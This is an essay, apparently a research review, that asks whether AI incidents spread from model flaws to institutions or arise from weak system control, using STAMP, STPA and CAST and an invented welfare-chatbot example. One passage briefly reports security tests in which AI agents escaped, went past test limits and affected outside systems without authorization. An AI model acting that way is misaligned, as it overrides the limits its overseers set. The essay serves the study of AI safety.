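# Testing whether AI incidents spread from model flaws to institutions

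## What is being tested, and why the answer matters

Many accounts of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe harm as spreading. In this cascade account, a model produces a flawed output, the output misleads a person, the person's mistake enters an organization's decisions, and an institution such as a court or welfare system suffers damage. Many safety engineering researchers hold a rival account, which traces accidents to weak control over a whole system and denies that any part of it has to fail first. Anyone with good enough records of past AI incidents could check which account fits them better.

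In an invented case that illustrates the disagreement, a regional benefits agency gives its caseworkers a chatbot for eligibility questions. One caseworker asks whether a claimant who has just received a one-off insurance payout can keep her housing support. The chatbot answers that she cannot, citing a rule that covers only regular income. The caseworker has forty files to close that day and accepts the answer. The agency stops the payments, demands £3,100 back, and copies the caseworker's reasoning into a template letter that goes to two hundred other claimants. Eleven months later a court annuls the decision, and the agency has to reopen every file that relied on the template.

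Failure or harm can occur at four levels in this story. At the model level, the chatbot gave a wrong answer. The individual level includes the caseworker, who believed it, and the claimant, who lost her housing support. The organization is the agency, which turned one mistake into a policy. The institution is a structure that many organizations and people depend on, in this case the welfare system and the courts (scientific publishing would be another example). A court that overturns one bad decision is doing its job, and the error has not damaged it. Two hundred such cases, or two hundred claimants who never appeal because they no longer expect a fair answer, would be closer to institutional harm.

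The test also needs a definition of an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed one after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and policymakers. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or legal protections for basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the same kind of event "could plausibly lead to" such harm but has not yet done so, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

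The benefits case qualifies because the definition includes the word "indirectly"; the chatbot itself took nothing from anyone. The definition covers "use" as well as "malfunction", so an event can qualify even when the AI system did exactly what its makers intended. A definition that covered only malfunctions would have decided the question in favour of the cascade before anyone looked at the cases.

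### A chain of failures and a failure of control

Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, describes the chain model that most engineers use, in which each failure follows directly from the one before. In her example of an exploding tank, moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the metal weakens, the tank ruptures when the pressure is too high, and flying fragments injure someone. Causation runs only one way, so the rupture has no effect on the corrosion. Prevention then looks simple. Engineers can remove one event from the chain, say by lining the tank with stainless steel, or put a barrier between two events, such as a screen that catches the fragments. For the benefits agency, this means a more accurate chatbot or a second caseworker who checks its answers.

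A failure of control, by contrast, happens when nothing keeps a process within safe limits. A person or device has to enforce those limits, and needs feedback about the process to do so. On this account, the benefits case starts well before the wrong answer. Nobody tested the chatbot against the agency's rulebook, and a quota of forty files a day left no time for checking. When the first angry claimants rang the call centre, its staff had no way of reaching the team that maintained the chatbot. The account treats the wrong answer as an ordinary event that a better-run agency would have handled without serious harm.

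Both accounts fit the facts, so a plausible story about an incident is weak evidence for either. Leveson also warns that an investigator tracing a chain of events backward from the loss has to stop somewhere, and that the stopping point, which is then called the "root cause", is largely arbitrary. An investigator who stops at the chatbot will therefore conclude that the incident began there.

### From dominoes to accidents without a broken part

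The chain has a long history in industrial safety. In 1931 Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, pictured an accident as five dominoes in a row. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health and safety, lists them as ancestry and social environment, worker fault, an unsafe act together with a physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to people's unsafe acts and thought the third domino was the easiest to remove. Later versions changed the first domino. In 1976 Bird and Loftus made it a lack of control by management, though the dominoes still fell in order.

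Most people in safety work now know the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares a hazardous technology's many layers of defence, such as alarms, trained staff and written procedures, to slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, which may lie dormant for years. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers and managers, though Reason notes that those decisions need not have been mistaken.

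By then, other researchers had begun to question whether an accident requires anything to fail. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents whatever their operators do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI and gives the two conditions for such accidents: the system's parts interact in complex ways, and they are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the others.

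The clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which Leveson recounts in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. It did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air. Every component had met its specification, so, as Leveson points out, more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

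The benefits case needs only a small change to become one of these accidents. If the chatbot quoted the rulebook perfectly and the agency updated it every quarter on schedule, but the law changed mid-quarter, the caseworker would follow instructions and the claimant would still lose her money. Leveson built a general model of accidents, called STAMP, on this idea, along with two methods: STPA for analysing possible accidents in advance, and CAST for analysing accidents that have happened.

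Safety researchers disagree about whether Reason's Swiss cheese model is a chain-of-events model or a systemic one. Leveson treats it as the old chain model redrawn, with the same stress on workers' errors. The criticism about workers' errors seems unfair, since Reason wrote his article largely against the habit of blaming the person nearest the accident. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, count it among the systemic models because its layers run from the front line up to the regulator and investigators use it to examine all of them. But Leveson has a point about structure, because an accident in Reason's model still requires a hole in every layer. For AI incidents, this means that finding problems in the AI model, the agency and the courts does not yet favour either the chain or the systemic account, since both predict problems at several levels.

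### Which way the causes run

In most layered models of accidents in aviation and industry, the causes start at the top, with the organization. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, turned Reason's idea into a coding scheme for air accidents, which they first developed on more than 300 accidents in US naval aviation. The scheme has four levels, "each influencing the next". For example, an organization short of money cuts training and flying hours. Supervisors then have to give difficult tasks to pilots who are not ready for them. Crews communicate badly, and a pilot makes an error. Investigators work in the opposite direction, from the error back to the organization.

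Accounts of AI risk tend to run the other way, from model flaws to institutions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) is a good example because it measures a flaw and then describes how the harm could spread. The experiment tested whether four language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, would hold back from causal conclusions that the evidence did not support. They did so in 91.7% to 100% of responses when the question was framed academically, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when a user wanted practical advice on the same statistics. The paper then sketches four layers of risk: wrong predictions, then interventions that leave an organization worse off, then errors nobody can trace, and finally an organization that can no longer correct itself or say who is accountable. It calls these layers a theoretical extension. The data cover only what models wrote in six Japanese-language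 scenarios, and no organization took part.

Other work on AI allows that problems can spread in both directions. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers, starting with hardware, and describes how a data error can spread through a faulty model into applications and then into the coordination of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It adds that poor reasoning by agents can strain the infrastructure below.

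Institutions can also cause flaws in models. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the arrests enter the data, and developers train the next model on them. The model is then biased, and somebody who examined only the model would record a model flaw. But the bias came from police practice and then fed back into it, forming a loop with no natural first step.

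*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is even harder to place. A health care model selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model may have predicted costs well, but it was defective if its purpose was to find the sickest people. Where the incident starts therefore depends on what the coder thinks the model was for. If a study leaves that judgment to each coder, the direction of causation it finds will reflect the coders' assumptions.

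The direction of spread therefore has to be tested, and aviation research offers a precedent. Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, applied Shappell and Wiegmann's scheme to 523 accidents to look for statistical links between pilots' errors and failings higher up in their organizations. The method would also work for AI incidents, but if failures at two levels often appear in the same reports, that shows only that they are connected. Dates or a documented mechanism are needed to show which came first.

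### What hangs on the answer

The two accounts imply that money should be spent in different places. Suppose the benefits agency makes 100 harmful decisions a year and 80 of them begin with a wrong answer from the chatbot. If the chain account is right and the supplier halves the chatbot's error rate, about 40 of those decisions should disappear. On the control account, the reduction could be much smaller, because an overworked caseworker whose decisions nobody checks will also act on an outdated memo or a misread rule, so some of the 40 would happen anyway. Leveson argues similarly that years of cost cutting had worn away the margin of safety at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, and that if one maintenance error had not set off the 1984 disaster, something else would have. A similar leak the year before gives this argument some support, though nobody can test it directly.

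A better model could make the remaining errors more dangerous. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe how people who see an AI system do well at one task come to trust it at others. A caseworker who rarely sees a wrong answer has less reason to check than one who sees them every week.

Improving models can still be worthwhile. Kroll and colleagues, who argue firmly for the systems view, call good performance on tests of fairness, robustness and the like necessary for responsible design, but they object that such results do not establish safety on their own. Dobbe adopts a stronger principle from Leveson, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The reactor case supports the claim that it is not sufficient. How often AI incidents resemble that case is an empirical question. If most begin with a plain model error, and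 no other failure would have caused them in its absence, then fixing models is the right priority regardless of the theory.

A complete test would need a sample of incidents not chosen for their fit with either account, which would be hard to get from databases that depend on what gets reported. For each incident, coders working independently would record what happened at all four levels and when, including the levels where nothing went wrong. They would apply both accounts to the same cases, with each account's predictions written down beforehand. Ideally, someone would check again after the developer had fixed the model, to see whether the harm stopped or recurred by another route.

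No published study appears to have tested both accounts on one representative sample of AI incidents, though several cover part of the question. Li and Harris had quantitative data, but on aircraft, and their scheme assumes that causes start at higher levels of an organization. The experiment on causal caution measured a model flaw but did not trace its effects. Ahmed and colleagues mapped how risks in human-AI work trigger one another. They concede that the strength and direction of the links "remain largely untested". *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) covers 8,356 hypothetical scenarios of AI agents causing trouble at work. Its main conclusion is that risks often emerge where workers and agents interact rather than from isolated model failures, although its largest single category, at 30.6%, is erroneous actions by agents.

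## State the cascade claim so that it can fail

Most published versions of the cascade are diagrams in which arrows connect the places where something can go wrong. An arrow is a weak claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which sketches how organizations can produce dangerous outcomes, states explicitly that its arrow marks a possibility and not a necessary consequence. No incident could contradict that claim, because it is consistent both with a chatbot's wrong answer ruining a welfare office and with the answer harming nobody. A testable version has to specify which failure comes first, how much more likely it makes the next one, and what should not happen if the claim is true.

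### What the published models claim

Ahmed and colleagues give the most detailed account of how problems spread between people and AI. They divide the work into four stages: people decide which tasks to hand over, work with the system, get feedback on how well it did, and build it into an organization's routines. Across these stages they identify six clusters of risk, namely misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability, loss of skill, goals that diverge from human ones, and anxiety about AI. Some of the links between these risks are specific enough to test. For example, a worker with too many outputs to verify starts taking shortcuts, and so trusts the system more than it deserves. A worker who relies on the system for years loses skill and then confidence.

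In this model, trouble can start with a wrong output, the nature of the task, or the worker's inexperience. It can also start with a remedy, because detailed explanations meant to help people catch errors may overload them and make them more likely to accept whatever the AI suggests. The evidence for these claims is a synthesis of other people's studies.

The four-layer cascade in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* at least has an experiment behind its first layer. Five of the six practical scenarios asked the models to help recommend or justify a course of action, for instance at a management meeting. Only 1 of those 200 responses stayed cautious about cause and effect. In the sixth scenario, which asked how the company should judge the matter, 34 of 40 did. The author noticed this split only afterwards, and it sets one scenario against five, so it is only a lead. If it holds up,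 a manager who asks for arguments in favour of a decision helps to produce the flaw, which makes it harder to say where the cascade starts.

The first link also looks easy to break. When the experimenter asked the models to reconsider from a causal perspective, 186 of 207 incautious answers became cautious again. The third layer would be hard to test even inside a real organization, because it consists of errors that build up "without identifiable causes".

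*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* describes an 11-layer stack through which failures can travel up or down. In an upward example, a badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train produces false warnings of defects, and the operator reschedules services unnecessarily. In a downward example, automated bidders in an energy market overload the control software and destabilize the physical grid. Failures can also loop, as when developers retrain a model on its own output. All of these are illustrations. The chapter's only data come from conference talks at which audience members marked which of 47 reliability issues they had ever considered. Most marked fewer than 20, but their answers measure awareness of the issues and are not evidence of how failures spread.

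Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, come closest to covering the institutional end of the cascade. They distinguish four levels at which AI can threaten a whole system: one model that everybody uses, several models that fail together, a model inside a large platform, and a model inside an institution such as a police force. The risk can appear at any of these levels, so a failure can reach the police without passing through the first three. They also doubt that simple linear accounts of cause and effect can explain such harm.

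Hacker and colleagues' argument is legal and conceptual, but it offers a useful threshold. They say false output becomes a systemic risk when there is enough of it to wear down trust in sources of information, including the evidence that courts use. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with child murder. That was terrible for him, but they say it may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional.

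One book, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), tabulates documented incidents in which a failure in one area, such as privacy, spread into others, such as ethics or data quality. Every row involves at least two areas, and the book argues from this that the areas should not be managed separately. But the table includes only incidents that spread, so every row would do so even if 99 incidents in 100 stayed where they began. One entry starts with the decision of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to collect people's photographs without their consent, which is not a model flaw.

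### Four parts that can fail separately

The linear cascade makes four claims at once:

- Origin: the first failure is in the model.
- Order: the levels fail in sequence, from model to individual to organization to institution.
- Transmission: a failure at one level raises the chance of a failure at the next.
- Dependence: without the model flaw, the later harm would not have occurred.

An incident can meet some of these four conditions and fail others, so a study should score them separately. Nobody believes that every incident follows the full sequence, so the claim also needs a threshold. For example, a researcher might predict, before reading any cases, that at least half of a sample will meet all four.

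*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) provides an example of a usable rule for coding origin. Coders assign each of 1,901 incidents to the first layer at which harm occurred. The layer is capability if a wrong output harmed the person it concerned, human interaction if someone turned a working system against another person, and systemic if the harm exists only in aggregate. The rules are short enough for two coders to apply independently, but they identify the first harm, which may come long after the first failure. Coders would assign the benefits case to capability because the claimant lost her housing support due to a wrong answer, even though the agency had neglected to test the chatbot months earlier.

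The result depends on whether that neglect counts as a failure. If every missing precaution counts, nearly all incidents start in an organization, because somebody could always have tested more. Counting no omissions would instead place the start of nearly all incidents wherever the first visible error was. A fair rule might count an omission only when it broke a standard that applied at the time, such as the agency's own procurement policy.

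To establish the order of failures, a researcher needs dates and a list of levels fixed in advance. Direction is easily muddled, as in the 11-layer stack, where the example of a "bottom-up" cascade goes from bad data at layer 6 down to a model at layer 5 and then up to an application at layer 7. A numbered list can also suggest a sequence that never happened. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures into four levels and apply them to security tests in which AI agents reached real systems. The agent finds a way out (level 1), carries on past the limits of the test (level 2), affects outside systems without authorization (level 3) and exposes weak oversight (level 4). The weak oversight existed before the agent did anything, so the numbering doesn't match the order in which the failures arose.

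A careless definition of transmission can guarantee the result of a test for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studies the link between model and individual. It cites a common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating when one should not. Under the first half of that definition, people can over-rely only on wrong answers, so overreliance will always follow a model error, whatever people do. Ibrahim and colleagues use a better criterion when they label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news reports. They ask whether people relied on the system without adequate checking. A caseworker can fail to check a chatbot's answer even when it is right, so a researcher could test whether wrong answers affect how often people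 over-rely.

Dependence is the hardest part to test because it concerns what would have happened without the chatbot's flaw. If a badly drafted housing rule confuses both the chatbot and the caseworkers, their errors will turn up in the same files. This looks like transmission, but the caseworkers would still make many of those errors if the chatbot were perfect. Evidence of dependence has to come from a change, such as a chatbot upgrade or a week when the chatbot was down.

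### The arithmetic of a simple chain

Let M, U, O and I stand for failures at the level of the model, the individual user, the organization and the institution. In the strictest chain, a level can fail only if the one before it has failed. The chance that a decision ends in institutional harm is then

P(I) = P(M) × P(U | M) × P(O | U) × P(I | O)

where P(U | M) means the probability that the individual fails given that the model has. The last three factors are the transmission probabilities.

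The following numbers are invented. The benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year with the chatbot's help, and the chatbot is wrong in 5% of them, or 500. Caseworkers accept 40% of the wrong answers, which leads to 200 wrong decisions. Of these, 10% end up in a template or an internal rule, so 20 errors become policy. One in 20 of those does lasting damage to the welfare system, for instance by convincing claimants that appeals are pointless. That makes one such event a year. Multiplying the three transmission probabilities (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05) gives 0.002, so each wrong answer has a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the institution.

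The formula implies that halving any one of the four factors should halve the harm, which might well be false. The harm should fall by the same amount whether the chatbot makes half as many errors, caseworkers accept half as many of them, or the agency lets half as many into its templates. Comparing offices that changed only one of these things with offices that changed none could test the prediction.

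A simple chain also implies that the model should affect the organization only through the individual. Once a researcher knows whether the caseworker's decision was wrong, knowing whether the chatbot was wrong should add no information about what the agency does next:

P(O | U, M) = P(O | U)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Checking it properly requires some wrong decisions that the chatbot did not cause, which the strictest chain does not allow. The example therefore adds 300 mistakes that caseworkers make on their own among the 9,500 decisions where the chatbot was right. The table gives two invented outcomes, one that fits the chain and one that contradicts it.

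| Chatbot's answer | Caseworker's decision | Decisions | Errors that become policy if the chain holds | Errors that become policy in a contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Right | Wrong | 300 | 30 (10%) | 10 (3.3%) |
| Wrong | Right | 300 | 0 | 15 (5%) |
| Right | Right | 9,200 | 0 | 0 |

In both outcomes, 50 of the 500 wrong decisions become policy, so a study that recorded only caseworkers and agencies would miss the difference. In the contrary result, a wrong decision is six times as likely to become policy when it came from the chatbot. Perhaps the chatbot gave ten caseworkers the same wrong answer, and the agency mistook their agreement for confirmation. Another 15 errors become policy even though the caseworker rejected them, which could happen if the agency's template software consulted the chatbot directly.

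Such a result would refute the simple chain but not the claim about origin, since those errors still began in the model. The result could also be misleading if the chatbot's errors tend to be more serious than the caseworkers' own. Recording each decision only as right or wrong would hide that difference, and the chatbot would then seem to have a direct effect on the agency when it had none.

The same table shows how far dependence can differ from a simple count. If each of fifty policy errors a year has a 1 in 20 chance of causing lasting damage, there are 2.5 damaging events a year on average, and the chatbot was involved in one of them. A perfect chatbot would prevent slightly less than one event, reducing the total to about 1.6, because caseworkers get about 3% of decisions wrong without it and would have mishandled about 16 of the 500 files anyway. The total would fall only to 2.0 if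 those files were unusually difficult and caseworkers would have got 100 of them wrong.

Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of conditional independence, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the agency adds a second AI system that misses one error in ten. Multiplying the two rates suggests that wrong answers will drop from 5% to 0.5%. But if the second system is built on the same model, it may misread a housing rule the same way the first did, and the rate could stay close to 5%.

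The last link in the chain has a similar weakness, because an institution depends on many organizations at once. If ten agencies each have an independent 10% chance of a disastrous year, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same chatbot, that chance could approach one in ten. Hacker and colleagues call this a monoculture effect. The damage from one agency's failure depends on how many others are failing too, so P(I | O) is not a fixed property of one agency.

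Incident databases contain very few of the numbers needed for these calculations. Someone might report the 20 errors that became policy, but hardly anyone would report the 300 wrong answers that a caseworker caught or the 180 wrong decisions that went no further. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how often failures spread. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories to classify causes and refuse to derive rates from them. They think researchers should estimate how failures propagate instead of relying on drawn diagrams. Such estimates would require records of handovers, independent checks, outcomes and the amount of use, most of which an agency could extract from its own logs.

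### Damage to an institution and its response

A failure has spread to an institution when the institution does its own work worse. A lawsuit, a public inquiry or a new law shows that people noticed the incident and acted on it, which is often a sign that the institution works. Counting one of these as the final step of a cascade can therefore make a failure seem to have spread when it did not. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers filed a brief citing non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. The court did not rely on those cases, and it fined the lawyers.

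Asking what would have happened if nobody had noticed the problem helps separate damage from responses to it. There would be no lawsuit, but the damage would remain and might get worse. In the benefits case, annulling the decision was a response, but it would be damage if other tribunals started treating the chatbot's misreading as settled law.

The distinction matters because responses are common in the records. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract what anyone did afterwards. They added nine kinds of response, including court action, regulation, compensation and denial, to an existing list and classified 6,893 entries that reported some action. At least one of the nine appears in 76.9% to 80.5% of the classified entries,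 depending on the collection. A coder who treated all these responses as institutional harm would find cascades in most of these entries. The paper's literature review comes close to doing so when it describes "systemic propagation" as a model failure that sets off legal and operational consequences.

News coverage exaggerates the pattern. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that courts and regulators act in public, while companies usually keep retraining, engineering fixes and monitoring changes private. The database therefore shows plenty of activity by institutions and little of what happened at the level of the model.

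Sometimes a response does cause damage. If the court's ruling forces the agency to reopen two hundred files and the appeals overwhelm a small tribunal, people with unrelated cases will wait longer. Denial can also prolong harm by keeping information from the regulators and courts that could have limited it. Coders can handle both complications by recording responses and damage separately, with a date for each. They should also expect some damage to have no response, and a collection built from news reports is likely to miss those cases.

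### Weaker versions and what they give up

Real failures are surely less orderly than a linear sequence, as a defender of the cascade can reply, and several of the published models already allow for this. But each allowance makes the claim harder to refute.

The mildest allowance is branching. One wrong answer may reach both the housing team and the fraud team, and each may act on it. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, describes a related case in which errors spread from one agent to others that depend on it, all within the same layer. With several routes, a single product no longer gives the probability of harm. For two independent routes with probabilities a and b, it is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This version remains testable as long as the researcher names the branches beforehand, because adding branches after reading each case could make any case fit.

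Allowing the cascade to skip levels makes the claim harder to test. If the agency lets the chatbot send out decisions automatically, no caseworker stands between the model and the organization, and the test of conditional independence no longer applies. A simple chain of four levels has three arrows, and allowing every forward skip raises the number to six.

A simple chain is much easier to disprove than a chain with all the skips. Each of the four levels either fails or does not, which gives 16 possible combinations. Fifteen numbers describe how often they all occur, because the shares add up to 100% and the sixteenth follows from the rest. A simple chain has only seven adjustable numbers, even if every level can also fail for reasons of its own, so most patterns of data would contradict it. A chain with all the skips has 15, so it can match any count of which failures occur together, and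 only dates or an experiment could prove it wrong.

A cascade claim that allows feedback no longer says where failures start. *Looking Forward* describes agents whose poor choices amplify weaknesses in the layers below them, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest that exhausted workers hand more over to AI, which deepens their dependence on it. If failures can travel backward as well as forward, there are 12 possible causal links among four levels, and the "first" failure may only be the earliest one somebody recorded. A feedback claim can still be tested if it specifies a delay. For example, it might predict that offices with more chatbot errors in one quarter will have more unchecked decisions in the next, and that those decisions will put more errors into the data for the chatbot's next update. Testing this requires repeated measurements of the same offices, which a collection of separate incidents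 cannot provide.

Researchers can limit these losses by testing the simple chain first, then adding one skip or loop at a time and writing down the reason for each before anyone looks at the cases. If the data fit only after all 12 arrows are added, predictions about direction or starting point can't distinguish the cascade from an account based on weak control.

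## State the systems-theoretic alternative on equal terms

The control account, like the cascade, needs clear assumptions and falsifiable predictions. Its most developed version is STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents as a set of assumptions about how accidents happen.

The central assumption is that safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to a whole system and depends on how the parts interact. The example given is air traffic. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many planes might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, a danger that inspecting each plane separately would not reveal. This could happen even if every plane was in perfect order and every schedule made sense by itself.

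The system therefore needs limits on how its parts behave together, which STAMP calls safety constraints. For instance, planes must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic control enforces this. An accident happens when a constraint is missing or poorly enforced. A broken part can cause this, but it can also happen when no part is broken, as in the chemical reactor accident.

STAMP uses "control" in a broad sense. In her analysis of an accident at Shell's Moerdijk plant, Leveson includes policies, procedures and shared values, and the handbook adds insurance, the courts and self-interest. In the benefits agency, a supervisor's spot check and a claimant's right to appeal are both controls. This breadth makes STAMP well suited to describing institutions but also hard to refute.

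A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. Dobbe lists four things it needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process works. Accidents often happen because that model does not match reality. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. It was normal for the sensors to also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements left this out. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

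### Looking for hazards before an accident

STPA uses these ideas to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the benefits agency buys a model that ranks claims by how likely they are to involve an overpayment. Each week, investigators suspend payment on the 50 highest-ranked claims and then look into them.

The analysts start with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Claimants might lose rent money they have a right to, and taxpayers might lose money to false claims. Next come hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The agency has at least two:

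- H1: An eligible claimant goes more than seven days without payment.
- H2: The agency keeps paying a claim that it has good reason to think is false.

H1 will not always cause a loss, because a claimant with savings may manage for a few weeks. "The model ranks a claim too high" is a possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components or causes at this stage, because doing so makes other causes easy to overlook.

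The analysts derive the safety constraints by inverting the hazards, so one constraint is that no eligible claimant may go more than seven days without payment. They can add another in case the first fails, such as a duty to notice the gap and make an emergency payment.

The second step is to draw the control structure. In the agency, the ministry sets a savings target, managers set the weekly quota of 50, and investigators suspend or restore payments. The diagram shows these control actions as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. Investigators tell managers how much they recover, and managers report savings to the ministry. The drawing may already show that nobody tells the investigators which of their suspensions were wrong, because appeals go to the legal department. An arrow means only that someone can send an order or a report, which may not arrive or which people may ignore.

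In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA defines four ways, which the table illustrates with an investigator's power to suspend a payment.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The investigator leaves a claim in payment despite proof of a stolen identity | H2 |
| Someone takes it when it causes a hazard | The investigator suspends an eligible claimant because the claim is in the top 50 | H1 |
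| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The investigator suspends the payment first and asks for a missing document three weeks later | H1 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The suspension continues for six weeks after the claimant proves her eligibility | H1 |

A complete description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter because an action such as suspending a payment is unsafe only in some of them. For example, an investigator suspends payment to an eligible claimant solely because of the claim's rank, which leads to hazard H1.

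The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would do this. The investigator may read a rank of 12 as strong evidence of fraud, when it means only that 11 claims scored higher. Or she may know the evidence is weak but have a quota to fill. A safe decision can also go wrong afterwards, as when an order to restore a payment waits three weeks for the next payment run. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes the method can find. Analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements, such as a rule that rank alone never justifies a suspension.

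The quota could cause harm even if the model made no mistakes. Suppose 30 claims a week involve overpayments. A perfect ranking would put those 30 at the top, and investigators would still suspend 20 innocent claimants to reach 50. If the current model gets only 20 of the 30 into the top 50, there are 30 wrongful suspensions a week. Perfecting the model would prevent ten of them, but the agency would have to change the quota to prevent the other 20.

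### Explaining an accident afterwards

CAST starts from a loss that has already happened. It has five steps:

1. Assemble the basic facts: the loss, the hazard behind it, the constraints that should have prevented it, and the events, described without blame.
2. Draw the control structure that was in place.
3. Examine each part of that structure, asking what it contributed to the loss and why.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture or changes over time.
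5. Recommend improvements, with someone responsible for carrying them out and a way to check that they work.

The third step is shaped mostly by a wish to avoid assigning blame. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, students learn to record each component's safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the context, and any flaws in the controller's understanding. If an investigator suspended the wrong claimant, the analysis would therefore record her action along with her quota and the appeal results that never reached her.

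In STPA, analysts have to imagine many ways a system might cause harm, most of which may never happen. CAST starts from one known outcome, which analysts can check against emails, logs and testimony. But knowing the outcome also creates hindsight bias. Once a claimant has lost her home, the missing link between the legal department and the investigators looks like an obvious defect, though the agency may have run without it for ten years.

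Organizations can learn to use CAST. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, describes a hospital safety team that was trained in CAST and then analysed an incident. The team found unsafe decisions by both frontline staff and the department's managers, and reasons for both. It analysed only one incident, using a version of CAST with seven enhancements meant to make the method more efficient and consistent for beginners. CAST is one of four systems methods in wide use, according to *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), and researchers have already applied it to a health care algorithm.

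### Adapting the methods to AI

STPA was developed around aircraft, power plants and similar machinery. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three very different AI systems. The first was a linear regression being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and error, which researchers in Canada were developing to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human approval. The third case covered image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months, and learned about the image generators from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. From these cases the team developed guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

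The four steps of STPA stayed the same, as did the basic logic of controllers, feedback and unsafe control actions. The third step needed the least adjustment. The four ways an action can become unsafe still applied, although the social setting often mattered more than technical timing.

Rismani and colleagues changed the first step more, adding losses of privacy, creativity and diversity, which matter little in the analysis of a power plant. They also drew the system's boundary around the processes of building and using the AI, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns from them.

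The control structure had to let components change roles. The sepsis alert is only information if doctors are free to ignore it, but it controls what they do if the hospital requires them to follow it, even if its official purpose is to support their decisions. Similarly, the agency's ranking model officially provides advice to the investigators, but under the quota it effectively determines whose payments stop.

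PHASE also adds a class of loss scenarios in which an AI system's abilities change faster than the safeguards around it, for example after retraining. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong. Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that systems in general tend to drift towards higher risk, and retraining may just make the drift faster and harder to notice.

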